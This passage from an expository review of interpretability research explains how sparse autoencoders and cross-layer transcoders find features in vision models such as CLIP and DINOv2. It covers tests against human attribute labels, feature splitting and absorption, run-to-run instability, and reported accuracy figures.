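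In the early layers, the class token contained almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most features responded either to one category or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven bird species, about 12 per cent of those in ImageNet. At layer 36, 90 features each covered a whole group, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments or warships. This suggests that later layers group related categories. But 90 features are less than 1 per cent of the features listed, and some groups are small. ImageNet has only two kinds of whale, so a feature that responds to both covers the whole group. Olson and colleagues do not say how many such features would occur by chance, and the experiment does not test whether the model builds objects from parts.

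### A test against human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested such features more strictly. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the final-layer class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, then compared the features with labels for 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. A feature scores 1 for an attribute if it is active on exactly the images that have the attribute, and 0 if it is active on none of them.

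Groups of up to three features matched the attributes better than single features did. A striped belly might correspond to one feature for stripes and another for bellies. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per attribute, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. For everyday scenes, one autoencoder with 2,048 features scored 0.40 above an untrained autoencoder of the same size. In the main tests, every type of autoencoder scored well below linear probes trained on the same activity, so the autoencoders had isolated only part of the information about the attributes in that activity.

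A feature may also match an attribute only because the attribute often appears alongside something else in the photographs. In one autoencoder, the feature that best matched "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its strongest examples, and one of them had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one. This gave 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. A good feature should switch on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears.

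In the bird test on CLIP, one type of autoencoder matched the labels increasingly well as the number of features grew to 2,048, but its response to the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Longer lists of features can therefore include some that happen to coincide with an attribute without tracking it. Klotz and colleagues recommend lists of moderate length. The edits are imperfect, since a blind check rejected about 11 per cent of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter. Features matched to unedited attributes also changed in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes.

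The same experiments cast doubt on some earlier measures of quality. One popular score measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. It hardly changed when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained one, or even with random numbers.

### Features that no single layer contains

A feature can span several parts of a network's architecture as well as several units. The later layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches with kernels of different sizes, and their outputs are joined at the end of the layer. Bozoukov found that features for animals lie mainly in the branch with 5 × 5 kernels, while colour features in layer 4d lie mostly in a 1 × 1 branch. But only about 40 per cent of the general animal feature in layer 4c, measured by the size of its direction, belongs to the 5 × 5 branch, so an autoencoder trained on that branch alone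 would receive less than half of the feature.

Residual connections also let a network spread a feature over successive layers. Suppose layer 5 adds half of the evidence for a wheel to the running total and layer 6 adds the other half. Separate autoencoders trained on each layer's output would find two weak wheel features, or might miss both, although later layers receive a single strong one.

Transcoders address part of this problem. While a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity at one point, a transcoder predicts what a part of the network will output from what goes into it, using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features found at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers as well. The predicted output of layer j is

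ŷⱼ = W₁→ⱼ z₁ + W₂→ⱼ z₂ + … + Wⱼ→ⱼ zⱼ

where zᵢ lists the active features at layer i and Wᵢ→ⱼ translates them into a contribution to layer j. If a wheel feature affects both layer 5 and layer 6, the transcoder can list it once.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two 12-layer versions of CLIP. They replaced only the small fully connected network in each layer and did not change attention, the exchange of information between tokens. The table shows how accurately one version classified images with 128 active features per token and layer.

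| Images | Original model | Class token replaced, all layers | All tokens replaced, last five layers | All tokens replaced, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.1% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 68.9% |

Replacing only the class token does not lower accuracy, but this is an easy test, because the class token can still collect information from patch tokens that the original layers have processed. Replacing all the tokens lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 11.5 percentage points. The transcoders captured about 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs on average, but their small errors built up over 12 layers.

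Chatzoudis and colleagues also calculated how much each earlier layer contributes to a given layer's predicted output. Most of the contribution came from the layer itself for patch tokens, but from many layers for the class token, where several early layers contributed as much as the last layer. On ImageNet-100, keeping only the four largest contributions to the final layer preserved the accuracy, while removing the single largest lowered it from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent. The difference was small on the other two sets of images, and on COCO accuracy was 43.0 per cent either way.

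The result shows that features found at layer 3 help to predict the output of the fully connected network in CLIP's last layer. These contributions do not show where the original model performed the computation, because that network receives only the running total and has no separate access to the features of layer 3. Ordinary transcoders, which use only a layer's own input, preserved accuracy about as well, so this test gives no reason to prefer the cross-layer description. Chatzoudis and colleagues chose it because it makes the contributions of different layers visible.

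The phrase "the features of layer 5" therefore has at least two meanings. It can mean the features readable from the activity at layer 5, many of which earlier layers may have produced, or the features that layer 5 itself computes, which a transcoder tries to capture. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first meaning from CLIP, whose later layers held both simple visual information and abstract categories when compared with brain scans. The two sets of features differ only slightly in a plain network such as AlexNet, but they can differ greatly in a residual network or a transformer.

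In a transformer, the features found in a layer also depend on which token is examined. DINOv2's early layers seem almost empty when only the class token is examined. Patch tokens can mislead too, because a token may carry information about another part of the image. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, passed patch tokens into a language model and labelled them using features learned from text. With DINOv2, the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within the object's bounding box 93 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent with CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models, but still much worse than DINOv2.

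A good list of features does not make the connections between them easy to read. In the pentagon, feature 1 produces a reading of 0.31 for feature 2 only because their directions overlap. A researcher who traced the weights, as others did for wheels and cars in InceptionV1, would find a connection that has no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central problem in moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model.

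### Different lists from the same activity

When an autoencoder is allowed more features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for dogs, for example, may be replaced by features for different breeds. A general feature can also fail to activate on some examples it should cover, which researchers call absorption. Suppose "dog" and "poodle" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing a poodle with both features at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing midway between them can represent the same activity at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors a poodle feature that includes "dog", and the dog feature then stays inactive on poodles.

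Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that no single length is correct for an autoencoder's list of features. Longer lists contained both features that shorter lists had missed and finer versions of features the shorter lists already had. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, many features broke down further. In a language model, a feature for Einstein was partly a combination of features for scientists, Germany and famous people. If they are right, an autoencoder does not find the smallest parts of a layer's activity.

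Two runs can also produce different features when the list length is the same. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. About 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. The others may correspond to something in the model, since two incomplete lists can both be accurate, but a feature's absence from one run is poor evidence that the model lacks it. This weakens comparisons such as the one between CLIP and DINOv2.

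The same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic tests often rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so these features probably reflect patterns in the text that remain after random processing. The same could happen with images, because untrained image networks preserve enough information for a probe to identify letters and colours. The control that Klotz and colleagues used does not rule this out, because they compared trained and untrained autoencoders on the same trained network. Their comparison shows that training the autoencoder matters, but not whether training the network does.

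Autoencoders also have features that are never active, and they leave part of the activity unexplained. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were ever active. The unexplained activity may matter more than its size suggests, since accuracy drops when transcoders are used in every layer.

### Improved methods and practical uses

Researchers have developed remedies for several of these faults. Keeping the number of active features fixed and also tying tables A and B to each other leaves fewer features that never activate. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, must rebuild the activity from a short part of its feature list as well as from the whole list, which helps keep general features intact. In Klotz and colleagues' tests on everyday scenes with CLIP, the Matryoshka autoencoder's response to edited images kept improving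 up to 2,048 features, while the other types declined at large sizes, but its scores were lower overall.

Thomas Fel and colleagues made the lists of features found in large image models considerably more stable from run to run by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of activity that real images had produced. A stable method could make the same mistake every time, so the features still need to pass tests, such as those that use edited images or interventions.

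The most discouraging practical results came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had been among the main developers of sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the team reported that classifiers built on sparse features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training data, and it then gave this line of research a lower priority. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that this is the wrong use for sparse autoencoders, because researchers who already know which concept they want and have labelled examples can train a probe directly. An autoencoder is more useful when they do not know what to look for. Stevens and colleagues, for example, found CLIP's Brazil feature without a set of labelled Brazilian pictures.
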